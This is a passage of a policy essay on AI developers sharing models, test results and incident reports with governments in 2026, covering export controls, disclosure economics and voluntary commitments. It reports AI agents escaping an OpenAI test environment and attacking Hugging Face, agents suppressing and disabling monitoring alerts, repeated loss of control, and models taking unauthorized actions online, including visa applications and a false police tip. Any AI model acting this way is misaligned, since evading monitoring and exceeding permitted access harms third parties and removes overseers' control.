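Commerce lifted the controls in stages. On June 26 it let a set of American organizations use Mythos 5 again, and Fortune (2026) reported the next day that it was unclear what Anthropic had done to satisfy officials. On June 30 it withdrew the controls on both models, and Fable 5 returned on July 1. In the meantime Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocks the Amazon technique more than 99 percent of the time but also blocks harmless coding requests more often. The company also promised the government earlier access to its strongest models, prompt notice of serious misuse, and computing power for official tests. Lutnick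 reserved the right to reimpose the license requirement if Anthropic broke its commitments or circumstances changed.

No public evidence shows that anything Anthropic had shared led to the order. Every report traces the order to a finding by Amazon's researchers, who could have made it with an ordinary account. A company that had refused all government testing would have been just as exposed to such an order.

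The possibility remains open, however, because the government never published its evidence. American officials had helped test Fable 5's safeguards in the weeks before release (Anthropic, *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, 2026). In July, Jeffrey Kessler, the head of the export-control bureau, told a House committee that the order rested on "our evaluation of the risks". When members pressed him on whether his bureau had done its own analysis, he said that assessment was CAISI's job (S&P Global, 2026). CAISI gets early access to Anthropic's models, and its test results may have counted against the company or in its favor, or nobody may have consulted them. In June, two Democrats and two Republicans in the House had asked Lutnick which technical evaluations lay behind the order and whether Anthropic had had a chance to fix the problem first (Office of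 Rep. Liccardo, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations*, 2026). Kessler's testimony did not settle either question.

Sharing does seem to have helped end the episode. Anthropic says CAISI tested both the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. Still, a developer deciding whether to cooperate will notice that government testing before the launch gained Anthropic three days. Kessler also told the committee that companies that stay away from the voluntary process set up in June now know his bureau has "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models". That may well lead more companies to submit models for testing, but their participation would hardly be voluntary.

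The government can reasonably argue that if a model with hundreds of millions of users had a dangerous flaw, officials could not spend a year writing a regulation and might be unable to reveal what they knew without helping attackers. Anthropic says the state should be able to block unsafe releases under a process that is transparent and grounded in technical facts, but it objected to the process used in this case. Others agreed, including Christopher Padilla, who ran export administration under George W. Bush and wrote on LinkedIn that the episode showed the risks of "ad hoc, transactional policymaking". The episode also harmed the public, since companies that used the models to find and fix their own vulnerabilities lost access for up to 18 days, and the EU's cybersecurity agency lost access too.

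### Cryptography

While testing unreleased models, Anthropic and OpenAI each found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. This information is more dangerous than a jailbreak, and they told the US government before publishing their *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* on December 5, 2026. They named no algorithms, kept their methods private, and see no immediate threat to the public.

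According to a summary on the news site Digg, The New York Times reported that the NSA had asked both companies to pause this research and to limit any further work to a small team coordinating with the agency. The joint statement announced no pause, although the companies have restricted access to the findings. If the report is right, the clearest known case of a developer volunteering a dangerous discovery led to a government request to pause the research.

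The request seems reasonable, because banks and hospitals need time to replace weak encryption and each additional result raises the chance that an attacker learns how to break it. Britain's cybersecurity agency confirmed that the discovery was new and valid, The Record reported, so the companies were not exaggerating. But the NSA has a conflict of interest in making the request. It protects American networks and also breaks into foreign ones, so a weakness that only the NSA and two companies understand is very useful to it. The cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser has argued for careful disclosure but against slowing the research, because such discoveries may not stay in one country or a few laboratories. If Goldwasser is right, a long pause would mostly delay the people working on repairs.

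This was also only a request, which the companies could apparently decline. After June, however, no American developer can be sure that a request from one part of the government will not lead to a license requirement from another.

### Protections that would answer these risks

A developer that doesn't want outsiders to find fault with its model can use fear of misuse as an excuse not to share it. It can cite Anthropic's troubles, although neither the designation nor the June order is known to have come from a confidential test. One way to check whether a company's fear is sincere is to offer protections against the specific harm it says it fears and see whether it still refuses.

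Theft is the easiest risk to guard against, because a government can run most tests without holding the weights. When it needs a copy, the agreement can specify which machines may store it, who may use it, and when it must be deleted. After deletion, though, the government can no longer repeat old tests on the same model.

An agreement can easily say that officials may use the model only to evaluate it and must report any software flaw it finds to whoever can fix it, but enforcing these limits is much harder. If the developer could read the logs of officials' use, it would see the government's classified questions. It would be better for an inspector with a security clearance to read the logs and report to a legislature or a court, so that enforcement doesn't depend on trusting either the company or the agency.

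Rules on onward sharing would keep test results from officials who buy software or decide on visas. The rules need an exception for serious danger, since a tester who discovers that a model can help someone build a weapon must be able to warn people with the power to act. This exception will be the main point of dispute, and a vague one would allow so much sharing that the rules would have little effect. The agreement could require the tester to describe the danger in writing and show the developer as much of the reasoning as secrecy allows.

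Separating the government's testers from its enforcers and buyers would help for a similar reason. CAISI and the export-control bureau both answer to the commerce secretary, who signed the June letter, so a developer cannot tell whether it is dealing with a testing lab or a licensing office. Complete separation would be a mistake, because test results protect people only if they reach officials with the authority to act on them. But the testers could have a director with a fixed term, and the enforcers could be required to disclose whether they relied on voluntary test results.

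Court review has the longest record of any protection, but its results are mixed. *Anthropic Challenges the Pentagon's Supply Chain Risk Determination* (Hickey, 2026) explains that the law behind the designation that the appeals court upheld gives a company 60 days to petition that court. Anthropic filed within days and waited more than six months for a ruling. The June order ended after 18 days, before any court could rule on its merits in the lawsuit another company filed on June 23. Judges also defer heavily to the executive on national security, as the refusal in April to suspend the designation shows. A developer would probably benefit more from a right to see and answer the evidence before an order takes effect than from a right to sue afterwards. Even two days would have been enough for Anthropic to show officials what Haiku 4.5 could do. For real emergencies, a law could let the government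 act at once and have the order lapse after a week or two unless a judge, who can read classified evidence in private, extends it.

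## Why do developers hold back test results and incident reports?

A stolen test report can't be run like a model and is of little use to a spy. Developers that fear theft or misuse should therefore be much more willing to share test results than model weights. An old argument in economics implies that almost every developer would publish its results even if nobody asked.

### Why silence ought to look bad

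*The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (Grossman, 1981) describes a seller whose boxes hold anything from zero to 100 apples. Buyers can't see inside, but they know the seller has counted. The seller may stay silent but may not lie. If the seller writes "at least six" on a box, buyers can work out that it holds exactly six, because a seller with seven would have written "at least seven" and charged more. If the seller writes nothing, buyers conclude that the box is empty. The seller therefore does best by writing the true number, even as a monopolist. Paul Milgrom published a similar result the same year, and economists call the process "unraveling".

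We can apply this to AI by assuming that each developer's model has a safety score, v, that only the developer knows. Scores are spread evenly from 0 (least safe) to 1 (safest). Customers and regulators treat each developer according to the score they believe its model has.

If every developer stays silent, outsiders assume each one has the average score of 0.5. Developers with scores above 0.5 therefore gain by publishing, so they do. Silence now means a score below 0.5, so outsiders assume the silent developers score 0.25, and everyone between 0.25 and 0.5 publishes too. The average of the rest falls to 0.125, more developers publish, and so on until only a developer with a score of zero has nothing to gain.

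If AI companies behaved this way, governments would need little more than a law against lying. But few industries do. In their review of the field, *Quality Disclosure and Certification*, Dranove and Jin (2010) put the question of why sellers don't all disclose voluntarily first among the theoretical problems. Grossman's result requires that publishing costs nothing, that outsiders can check what the seller tells them and know that the seller has the information, and that buyers draw the right conclusion from silence. None of these conditions holds very well for AI developers.

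### A small cost

In 1983 Robert Verrecchia modeled what happens when publishing has a cost. Smith's *Disclosure and Financial Markets Lecture 8* explains a simplified version of the model. The cost, c, might be the staff time needed to write and verify a report, or the value of what rivals learn from it. A developer that publishes a score of v ends up with v − c.

Developers with scores below some threshold t will now stay silent. Their scores are spread evenly between 0 and t, so outsiders treat each of them as having the average score, t/2. A developer with a score of t does equally well either way, so t − c = t/2, where c is the cost of publishing. This gives t = 2c. If c is 0.1, t is 0.2 and a fifth of developers stay silent. A developer with a score of 0.15 would get only 0.05 by publishing, so it stays silent and gets 0.1. One with a score of 0.3 gets 0.2 by publishing, so it publishes.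 Once c is above 0.5, even the safest developer stays silent.

In Verrecchia's model, disclosure costs every firm the same amount, whereas a lawsuit costs more when the results are bad. This difference need not change which developers publish. If only developers with scores below 0.5 had to pay the 0.1, the cutoff for publishing would still be 0.2, because those above 0.5 would publish with or without the cost.

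Outsiders can't tell whether a silent developer scored 0.02 or 0.18, but they know that the silent developers are the lowest-scoring fifth, so a regulator with few inspectors would know where to send them.

### An excuse for silence

Regulators have a harder problem when they don't know whether a developer has any results to publish. Ronald Dye modeled this in 1985. Let p be the chance that a developer has tested its model, and assume that a developer that hasn't tested cannot prove that it hasn't.

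Suppose p is 0.5 and there are 100 developers. Fifty have no results, so they are silent, and their average score is 0.5. Of the fifty that do have results, those with scores below some line t keep quiet and hide among the untested. There are 50t of them, with an average score of t/2. Outsiders treat every silent developer as the average of the whole mixture, and a developer exactly on the line is indifferent between publishing t and getting that average:

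t = (50 × 0.5 + 50t × t/2) / (50 + 50t)

This simplifies to t² + 2t − 1 = 0, so t = √2 − 1, or about 0.41. About 21 of the fifty developers with results hide them. Outsiders see 71 silent developers and can't tell which 21 are hiding results, so they treat all 71 as if they had scored 0.41, including one that scored 0.1 on its own tests.

The excuse gets weaker as outsiders become more certain that results exist. The line falls to about 0.24 when p is 0.9, and to about 0.09 when p is 0.99. A government could therefore reduce hiding by making developers state truthfully which tests they ran, even without seeing the results.

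Smith suggests that disclosure costs better explain silence when managers clearly have the information, and that Dye's model suits cases where investors can't tell whether they do, such as drug trials that finish at unpredictable times. Both cases occur in AI. Hardly anyone doubts that a leading developer tests whether its models help with biological weapons, so if it publishes nothing, the likely reason is the cost of disclosure. Incidents are closer to Dye's model, because outsiders can't tell whether a developer that reports none had none, failed to notice them, or is hiding them.

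A developer may fail to report an incident because it hasn't noticed it. In July 2026, AI agents (systems that use a model to carry out tasks with little human direction) got out of an OpenAI testing environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. KQED reported that Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion days before OpenAI connected the attack to its own tests. State laws now set deadlines for reporting serious incidents, but these do little good while the developer doesn't know about an incident.

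### Claims that outsiders can't check or don't care about

The apples in Grossman's example are easy to count, but nobody can verify his contrasting example, "I am the best ulcer doctor in the world", because it's unclear what "best" means. A developer's claim that its safeguards are strong can't be verified for the same reason. A score on a named test is better, but only if the developer also reveals how it ran the test, including whether the safeguards were on. When outsiders can't tell a careful test from a careless one, a careful developer gains less by publishing its results.

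Buyers may also fail to penalize companies for withholding information. *Products Liability, Signaling and Disclosure* examines a market in which a small fraction of consumers always buy as if the product were very safe. These consumers raise profits for both safe and unsafe products, and companies have less reason to disclose.

Even a customer who fully understands the risks may not care about them if someone else would suffer the harm. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were experimental versions under test, and a business choosing a coding assistant has little reason to pay OpenAI less because OpenAI's tests endanger other companies. This seems to me the largest gap between the theory and the AI industry.

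Competition affects which results a developer would rather publish. Smith explains that a company gladly releases good news that will discourage its rivals and is slower to release good news that would encourage them. Some AI test results are both good and bad news. A model that excels at finding software flaws may worry regulators, but it will interest customers with software to fix. A model that disobeyed its testers has no such appeal. This suggests that developers will be more open about dangerous abilities than about failures of control.

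### The incentive not to look

If a law required developers to publish everything they find, so that they couldn't hide bad results, they could still comply by looking for fewer problems.

In Dye's example, disclosure is voluntary and one developer hasn't yet tested its model, while half the others in the market have. If the developer doesn't test, outsiders treat its model as if it had scored 0.41. If it does, it can publish any score above 0.41 and hide any lower one, which gives it an average of about 0.59. The test is therefore worth about 0.17 to the developer, which will pay up to that much to run it.

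Now suppose the law makes developers publish every result. Outsiders can infer that a silent developer hasn't tested, so they rate it as average, at 0.5. A developer that tests has to publish whatever it finds, so its rating will also average 0.5. Testing is now worth nothing to the developer, and it won't test if doing so costs anything.

Matthews and Postlewaite (1985), in *Quality Testing and Disclosure*, found that a duty to disclose test results can discourage sellers from testing, even in a model where testing is free. Without the duty, buyers suspect that a silent seller has tested its product and hidden the result, which pushes sellers to test and publish. With the duty, buyers can believe a seller who claims to have no results, so sellers can avoid bad news by not testing.

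Polinsky and Shavell (2010), in *Mandatory Versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks*, made the model more realistic by giving firms different testing costs and letting them set their own prices. Under a duty to disclose, firms still have some reason to test, because knowing a product's risk helps them choose a better price, but they test less than they would under voluntary disclosure. A duty therefore makes more of firms' existing information public but leads them to collect less. Polinsky and Shavell show that either effect can be larger.

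Less testing isn't always a loss to society. Shavell (1994), in *Acquisition and Disclosure of Information Prior to Sale*, concluded that sellers investigate too much when disclosure is voluntary, and that requiring them to disclose is desirable. A seller may pay for a test that merely moves money from the buyer to itself. *Disclosure Rules in Contract Law* finds that this conclusion holds when buyer and seller start out equally informed. When the seller already knows more before investigating, a duty to disclose no longer gives the ideal result, and under some conditions voluntary disclosure does better. AI developers are in this position because their staff have watched a model throughout its training before any formal safety test begins.

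Shavell's point about wasted tests applies less well to AI. If a test shows that a model will help with a biological weapon, the developer may fix the model, which mostly benefits people who never bought it. A fall in testing is therefore more worrying for AI than for diamonds or houses.

The remedy is to regulate testing as well as disclosure. Polinsky and Shavell note that if the government could do this perfectly, a duty to disclose would no longer discourage anyone from testing. In practice, regulators know too little to write complete rules. American law requires bicycle makers to test their brakes for a 150-pound rider, but not for a heavier one, and it doesn't require them to test how long the brake cables last. A list of required AI tests would have similar gaps, and new ones would appear whenever models gained abilities that regulators hadn't anticipated.

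Liability can also change the incentive to withhold information. Polinsky and Shavell find that mandatory and voluntary disclosure would work equally well if companies had to compensate customers for all harm, however careful the companies had been, because customers would no longer need to know the risk. Full compensation would be hard to achieve for AI, since many victims would not be customers and the worst harms could exceed what a company could pay.

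### Results as evidence

On November 16, 2026, California sued OpenAI over the attack on Hugging Face. About 700 agents took part over roughly two and a half days, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). Rob Bonta, the state's attorney general, alleges that OpenAI misled the public about its safeguards and created a public nuisance. He wants a court to order the company to change its practices and give up any profits from the alleged violations. He also wants the court to fine each of the two defendants $2,500 for every violation the state proves.

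California's lawsuit against OpenAI relies heavily on the company's own disclosures. Attorney General Bonta's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* states that OpenAI lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, a figure OpenAI had given his office. Boone (2026) reports in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* that Bonta also uses two of the company's publications. In the first, from October, OpenAI reported that agents working inside the company had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring. The second, published a month later, presented research finding that models become harder to supervise as they become more capable.

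A lawyer at another developer might read this and advise publishing less. But California also faults OpenAI for withholding information. The company had publicly disclosed only 27 of the incidents, Xinhua reported, and the state treats the omission of the rest as evidence of deception. It also accuses OpenAI of answering subpoenas with blog posts, other public material and redacted copies of a few dozen external messages. OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, told the Associated Press that the company had been transparent, had published detailed technical and independent reports, and was sharing information with Bonta's office. He added that the suit seemed to single out OpenAI for a problem that every major AI lab has identified. No court has ruled on the state's allegations.

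Silence about the attack itself would have done little to protect OpenAI, because Hugging Face knew about it. OpenAI announced the incident on July 21. Two weeks later, 15 state attorneys general told the company to preserve everything related to it, according to MLex's *US state AGs tell OpenAI to preserve materials* (2026). Their letter (Iowa Attorney General, 2026) cites news stories about the attack, so they weren't relying only on OpenAI's account. Alabama issued a subpoena later in August, according to the Alabama Attorney General's *Attorney General Marshall Launches Investigation Into OpenAI and Sam Altman* (2026). The incidents that nobody outside the company had noticed are a better test of whether disclosure is risky. OpenAI's admission of those incidents gave Alabama a number it probably couldn't have found by itself.

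Part of California's case concerns the gap between what OpenAI promised and what it did. A developer can close such a gap by being more careful or by promising less, and promising less is easier. Suits like this one may therefore lead developers to make vaguer voluntary safety statements.

California also faults OpenAI for omitting or removing safeguards while it experimented with its models. Government testers often ask for models without safeguards, but California objects that OpenAI ran such models without proper oversight in an environment they could escape from. A developer could respond by building better containment, but it could also run fewer of these tests.

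On the other hand, California's suit makes ignorance less attractive. Bonta alleges that in the weeks before the attack, OpenAI missed or ignored signs that its agents had escaped. If courts treat poor monitoring as a fault in its own right, a developer can't protect itself by not looking. The models of testing and disclosure omit this risk, since firms in them face no penalty for failing to test. How much this liability helps will depend on whether a plaintiff can prove what a company would have found.

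Florida's suit against OpenAI, filed in June 2026, shows how useful a company's public statements are to a plaintiff. The Florida Attorney General makes allegations about those statements from personal knowledge, and about everything else only on "information and belief", the legal term for what a plaintiff thinks is true but can't vouch for directly. The state alleges that OpenAI gave its GPT-4o model a one-week safety evaluation, and that its own preparedness team later admitted the process had been "squeezed", according to Fox Business' *5 most explosive claims from Florida's lawsuit against OpenAI, Sam Altman*. Outsiders need that kind of candor to judge how much a test is worth, but the next team asked about a rushed evaluation will know that this admission was used in a lawsuit, and may be less open as a result.

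### Launch dates, investors and a company's own rules

A bad result can delay a developer's work even if nobody sues. Florida alleges that when OpenAI's safety staff asked for more time to test GPT-4o, the chief executive, Sam Altman, personally overruled them. After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI said it would slow the development of new models while it overhauled its research and training systems, according to Insurance Journal's *Alabama AG Launches Probe Into OpenAI After Hugging Face Breach* (2026). The company was then preparing to sell shares to the public, which made news of lost control especially unwelcome. But companies that sell shares must tell investors about serious risks, so going public also gives a developer a reason to disclose some bad news.

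Some developers have written rules that require them to add safeguards or postpone a release if a test result is worrying. These rules are meant to give test results consequences, but they also give a team with a launch date a reason to hope for a reassuring one, and perhaps to stop testing once it gets one. The rules also give critics a standard to judge developers by. In February 2026, a watchdog group claimed that OpenAI had violated California's AI safety law, which holds large developers to their own published rules, by releasing its GPT-5.3-Codex model. OpenAI disputes this, as Fortune's *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim* (2026) reported.

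A rule that requires safeguards only when a test shows danger lets a company avoid the expense by testing badly. Requiring safeguards unless tests rule out the danger removes that incentive. Several companies took this stricter approach to biological weapons in 2025. It means assuming the worst when there is no evidence, as Grossman expected buyers to do.

Developers can also publish results too late to be much use. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 and published its first safety report on the model about three weeks later. The report was short and gave little detail about tests for dangerous abilities. Google said that the March version was experimental, that it had already tested the model for safety, and that it intended to publish a report when the model became generally available.

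Google may have had nothing to hide. A careful report takes time to write, and competition often sets the launch date, so the delay fits a modest disclosure cost, as in Verrecchia's model, at least as well as it fits concealment. But members of the public were already using the AI model during those three weeks, whatever Google called it. If a company can decide that a widely used version isn't a release, it can also decide when its promise to report begins.

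### Why some bad news comes out

Companies in every industry publish more bad news than models of voluntary disclosure predict. Smith cites a 2020 study by Bertomeu, Marinovic and Ma, which found that these models couldn't account for how often managers issue gloomy forecasts. The models assume that managers care only about today's share price. Managers may also want a reputation for being forthcoming, or fear that investors will sue them for revealing a problem too late.

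Reputation matters to AI developers because outsiders can check so little of what they publish. A company that has admitted failures before is easier to believe when it reports a success. This may be partly why Anthropic told the State Department about its model's visa applications. Reputation matters more to a company that expects to need it for years than to one that thinks the next few months will decide who wins the market.

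Publishing may also help companies recruit. Researchers build their careers on published findings, and people who join a company to work on safety may leave if it withholds theirs. It is hard to measure how much this affects what companies publish. Staff can also voice concerns themselves. California's complaint quotes current and former OpenAI employees warning of a "meaningful risk" of catastrophic and irreversible loss of control. A manager who expects a bad result to become public anyway has good reason to publish it first, with an explanation and a list of fixes.

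Bad news can also help a company influence the rules. Pusateri said OpenAI would work with Bonta's office on safety standards "for the entire industry". Such standards would bind OpenAI's competitors too, whereas the court order California wants would bind only OpenAI. Research showing that capable models are generally hard to supervise supports the case for common standards and makes OpenAI's failures look less unusual.

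These motives all make developers more willing to disclose some kinds of bad news than others. A developer gains most by publishing a problem that its rivals share, that it has already fixed, or that somebody else is about to reveal. It gains least from reporting an unsolved problem that only its own staff have seen, although a regulator would probably want to hear about that first. When California sued, more than 50 of the incidents that OpenAI had acknowledged to the state were still not public. Outsiders could not tell whether those incidents were too minor to mention or included the worst ones.

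## What have companies shared when they could refuse?

Despite these incentives, the largest developers have promised since 2023 to share models, test results and news of failures with governments. Companies announce these promises publicly, but most of what they have delivered is confidential, and outsiders have been able to verify very little of it.

### The promises of 2023

In July 2023 the White House announced that seven companies, including OpenAI, Google, Meta and Anthropic, had made eight voluntary commitments on AI. Eight more companies joined that September, and Apple became the 16th in July 2024. Among other things, they promised to have people inside and outside the company test models before release and to protect unreleased weights. They also promised to share information about risks with each other and with governments, and to report publicly on what their models could do,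 but none promised to give a government a model.

The commitments that concerned particular models applied only to models more powerful than any on the market at the time, so a company could sign and never build a model they covered.

In June 2023 Rishi Sunak, then Britain's prime minister, announced that Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic would give his government early or priority access to their models. At the Bletchley Park summit that November, leading developers and a group of governments agreed that governments should help to test new models before release. They did not publicly specify which models governments would test, how early, or with what kind of access.

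### Scoring the White House commitments

In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Jennifer Wang, Kayla Huang and colleagues (2025) turned the eight commitments into a detailed rubric and scored all 16 companies on what each had publicly disclosed. OpenAI scored highest, at 83 percent, but the average was only a little over half. Companies did worst on protecting unreleased model weights, averaging 17 percent, with 11 of the 16 scoring zero.

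The researchers could credit only what companies had published, so a company that scored zero may still have guarded its weights, and it may have good reasons not to describe its defenses. But the score does show that two years after 11 companies made this promise, the public could not tell whether they were keeping it. Wang and colleagues recommend that companies that make public commitments also disclose how they meet them, in a form others can verify.

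The promise to share information with governments is even harder to score from public documents, because a company that briefs officials every week could leave no more public trace than one that shares nothing.

### Testing by agreement

Politico reported in April 2024 that most of the leading labs had still not let UK AISI test their models before release, although Google DeepMind had come closest. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, told Politico that pre-deployment testing was a nice idea but very difficult to implement. Two months later, however, Anthropic gave the institute Claude 3.5 Sonnet before releasing it.

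In August 2024 OpenAI and Anthropic signed memorandums of understanding with the US AI Safety Institute, which the Trump administration later renamed CAISI. Communications of the ACM's *OpenAI, Anthropic to Share their Models with the U.S. Government* reported that the companies agreed to provide new models both before and after public release. By the end of the year the American and British institutes had jointly tested an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 and published their findings. The US institute found that known tricks could get past Claude's built-in safeguards in most cases. Readers could therefore compare the companies' own descriptions of the two models with a government account.

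Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI signed agreements with CAISI in May 2026. NIST, CAISI's parent agency, announced that CAISI had also renegotiated its earlier partnerships to fit the commerce secretary's instructions and the administration's AI plan. The agreements cover testing before and after release, joint research, and work in classified settings. Specialists from across the government can take part and give feedback through a task force that CAISI convenes.

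CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations by then, well beyond what Britain was getting in early 2024, and developers could have refused all of them. But the announcement gave only the total, leaving out which models were tested, how long testers had each one, what they found, and what the developers changed as a result.

The agreements serve purposes besides safety. NIST listed as one benefit a clear view of "the state of international AI competition". A government might want that information even if no model were dangerous, and developers may be more willing to share it with a government that wants them to win.

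### The June 2026 executive order

Each developer negotiated its own terms in its agreement with CAISI. On June 2, 2026, President Trump ordered officials to design a common framework for the models best at hacking (section 3 of the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*).

Under Section 3(a) of the order, the Treasury, the NSA and the government's civilian cybersecurity agency must develop a classified process for measuring models' "advanced cyber capabilities" and set a threshold above which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The NSA's director makes that decision after consulting other officials, including the national cyber director and the president's science adviser. Only hacking ability matters, so a model that was very good at designing pathogens but poor at finding software flaws would fall outside the order.

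A developer may find it hard to contest the NSA's decision. The law firm Wilson Sonsini points out on its WSGR Data Advisor site that the order doesn't define advanced cyber capabilities, sets no deadline for officials to respond, and lets them share assessments with developers only "as appropriate".

Section 3(b) sets out voluntary steps for developers. A developer can ask whether a model under development is covered. If it is, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "other trusted partners", and work with officials to choose those partners. The 30 days are a maximum, so a developer that offered three days would still be within the framework. The figure in an earlier draft was reportedly 90 days.

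This access period ends before public release, although news reports often described it as access 30 days before public release. Suppose a developer plans to give a model to selected banks on September 1 and to everyone on October 1. The government's access could begin on August 2, giving officials a month with the model before the banks received it. That is useful if the purpose is to repair government systems before anyone else can attack them.

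In return, the order provides for "appropriate" protections for confidentiality, cybersecurity and intellectual property, along with limits on how officials use the model and guards against misuse by insiders. These protections cover most of what developers fear when they hand over a model. But the order doesn't define "appropriate", and under section 5(c) it creates no right that anyone can enforce in court against the government. If a model leaked from a government laboratory, its developer would need to rely on a contract or some other law.

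Section 3(c) provides that nothing "in this section" authorizes mandatory licensing or approval of new models. That limits what officials can do under section 3, but not under other laws. WSGR Data Advisor warned that the clause did not mention export controls, and that a model the NSA designated for its hacking ability would be a strong candidate for such controls. Ten days after Trump signed the order, the Commerce Department used export controls against Anthropic's two newest models.

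The order does not penalize developers that decline to take part. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all welcomed it. Dent (2026) reported in *OpenAI will let the US government review its AI models before release* that OpenAI had said it would comply. The companies risked little by making these statements in the first week of June, because the framework did not yet exist.

### An unpublished framework

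Officials had 60 days, until August 1, to finish the framework. In early July they were negotiating with companies over benchmarks, timetables, and who should get access to new models at home and abroad, according to a Financial Times report cited in *US in talks with AI companies over voluntary standards for new models* (Stan, 2026).

On August 3 a White House official confirmed that the framework was final but gave no details of its contents, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*. But SiliconANGLE's *White House invites AI companies to review its new AI safety framework* (2026) reported that company representatives would see a draft the next day. *白宫召集AI巨头闭门会，美版AI模型监管框架确定了？* (Gao, 2026), in the Chinese business newspaper Yicai, added that people at the meeting were still discussing whether to hold another one to settle details. Most likely,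 the White House had finished its own text by the deadline and companies still hoped to change it.

More than ten companies attended the meeting, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and Microsoft. Attending did not mean joining the framework, and the White House does not appear to have published a list of participants. Even with a list, outsiders could not have known what the companies had agreed to do, because the framework was still secret in September.

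Gao cites two people as saying that the administration will not, for now, ask for tests of open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. This is surprising because testing before release matters more for open models than for closed ones of equal ability. A developer can withdraw a model that runs on its own servers, as Anthropic did in June, but it can't recall weights that thousands of people have copied. Officials may have decided that the most dangerous models are closed at present, or they may have wanted to avoid a fight with companies that favor open release, such as Meta and Nvidia.

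By then it was also becoming unclear how freely a company could refuse. In late June, at the government's request, OpenAI limited the first release of its GPT-5.6 models to a few trusted partners, and officials had to approve some customers individually, Gao reports. Jessica Ji, an analyst at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, called the result a "soft compliance system" and said a company has no real room to refuse once the White House decides its model threatens national security. Five Democratic senators complained that companies were getting shifting instructions instead of clear public rules.

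That makes the record after June harder to interpret. If a company hands over a model because it fears an export order, no law has required it to share, but we can learn little from its behavior about what companies would do if they felt free to refuse.

### Which government tests first

UK AISI had been testing models under similar voluntary arrangements, but in September 2026 Anthropic did not give it access to an important model, Claude Mythos 5.1, before release. According to Infosecurity Magazine, the Financial Times revealed this, and Liam Byrne, a member of Parliament, responded on September 9 that Britain could not lead on AI security if its institute couldn't test the most advanced models before release.

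Two weeks later Politico reported a broader request from the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director that OpenAI and Anthropic let American officials test new models first. *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) says a British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg. A senior American official said the administration wanted to secure US systems before sharing models with partners, and that this had been its policy for every new frontier model "because they're American companies".

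The security argument has some force. If a model can find unknown flaws in widely used software, each additional group with access could cause a leak, and the government has good reason to fix its own systems first. But British hospitals and banks run much of the same software, so the delay protects American systems partly by leaving an ally less prepared. It also removes a second set of testers who might notice what the first missed.

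UK AISI had recently shown that it could do that. On August 4 it reported that Claude Mythos 5 had taken unauthorized actions on the live internet during one of the institute's own cybersecurity tests. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) confirmed the incident and explained that the testers had deliberately given the model internet access and run it without its cyber safeguards. About a month later, the institute did not get the next version, Mythos 5.1. Anthropic had said that this version was available only to a set of American organizations and that it was working with the US government to widen access. There is no sign that the company was retaliating.

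The Telegraph reported on October 11 that the administration had reversed itself. The White House, OpenAI and Anthropic did not immediately respond to Reuters' questions, according to The Straits Times, so the reversal rests on that one report. If the report is right, the companies are allowed to share their models with Britain, but they could still decide not to, or agree to wait again if Washington asks.

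### The September accord

On September 29, Trump and executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a one-page agreement at the White House. Reports give the agreement two different names and disagree about how many companies backed it. Trump spoke of a large group of leaders, and news stories listed executives who had come to the lunch as well as those who had signed. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) and *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* (Duball) both list the same six companies as signatories. Their list matches the executives named in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026): Dario Amodei, Sundar Pichai, Mark Zuckerberg, Jensen Huang, Greg Brockman and Elon Musk.

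Microsoft and Amazon did not sign the accord, although Satya Nadella and Jeff Bezos attended the lunch, according to The Next Web's *Zuckerberg drafted Trump’s AI accord, but Microsoft and Amazon didn’t sign* (2026). Only four months earlier, Microsoft had agreed to let CAISI test its models, so not signing is weak evidence that a company refuses to cooperate.

The accord has fewer than 400 words, according to New Vision's *What's in Trump's AI deal and who has reacted?* (2026). The companies agreed to set up "robust internal controls" for areas such as cybersecurity and biological and chemical threats. Each would hire an independent auditor to assess whether the controls work, and a committee of its board would review reports from internal and external auditors. The companies also promised to ensure that their models do not "hack or access technical systems in unintended ways", according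 to the text quoted in The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026).

Under these reported terms, the government would receive no models, test results or incident reports. The auditor would report to the company's board, which would decide whether to tell officials about any alarming findings. Outside audits could still improve on what companies do now, but much depends on who picks the auditor and what the auditor may see. Rugaber and colleagues point out that the companies were already taking some of these steps or had already promised to.

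The Next Web, citing Semafor and Politico, reported that Zuckerberg drafted the accord. He had discussed the idea with House Speaker Mike Johnson at a state dinner the week before, and he sent a draft around before the lunch. Companies often know better than officials which controls are practical, so their involvement is not a flaw in itself. But when one company writes a text that its competitors must all accept, the commitments will tend to be ones that all of them can easily meet.

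Trump called the accord "morally binding" but announced no way to enforce it. He suggested that a board of about ten people might oversee it. The text says that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws and regulations" over time. Amodei, who had been calling for slower development, told reporters that how to address the risks was "still under discussion".

### Twenty visa applications

The accord was ten days old when the White House learned of incidents that seemed to fit its terms closely. Anthropic had discovered in late September that its models had been using government websites without permission during tests. The incidents included the 20 visa applications, the first of them in May, and a false homicide tip to Philadelphia police.

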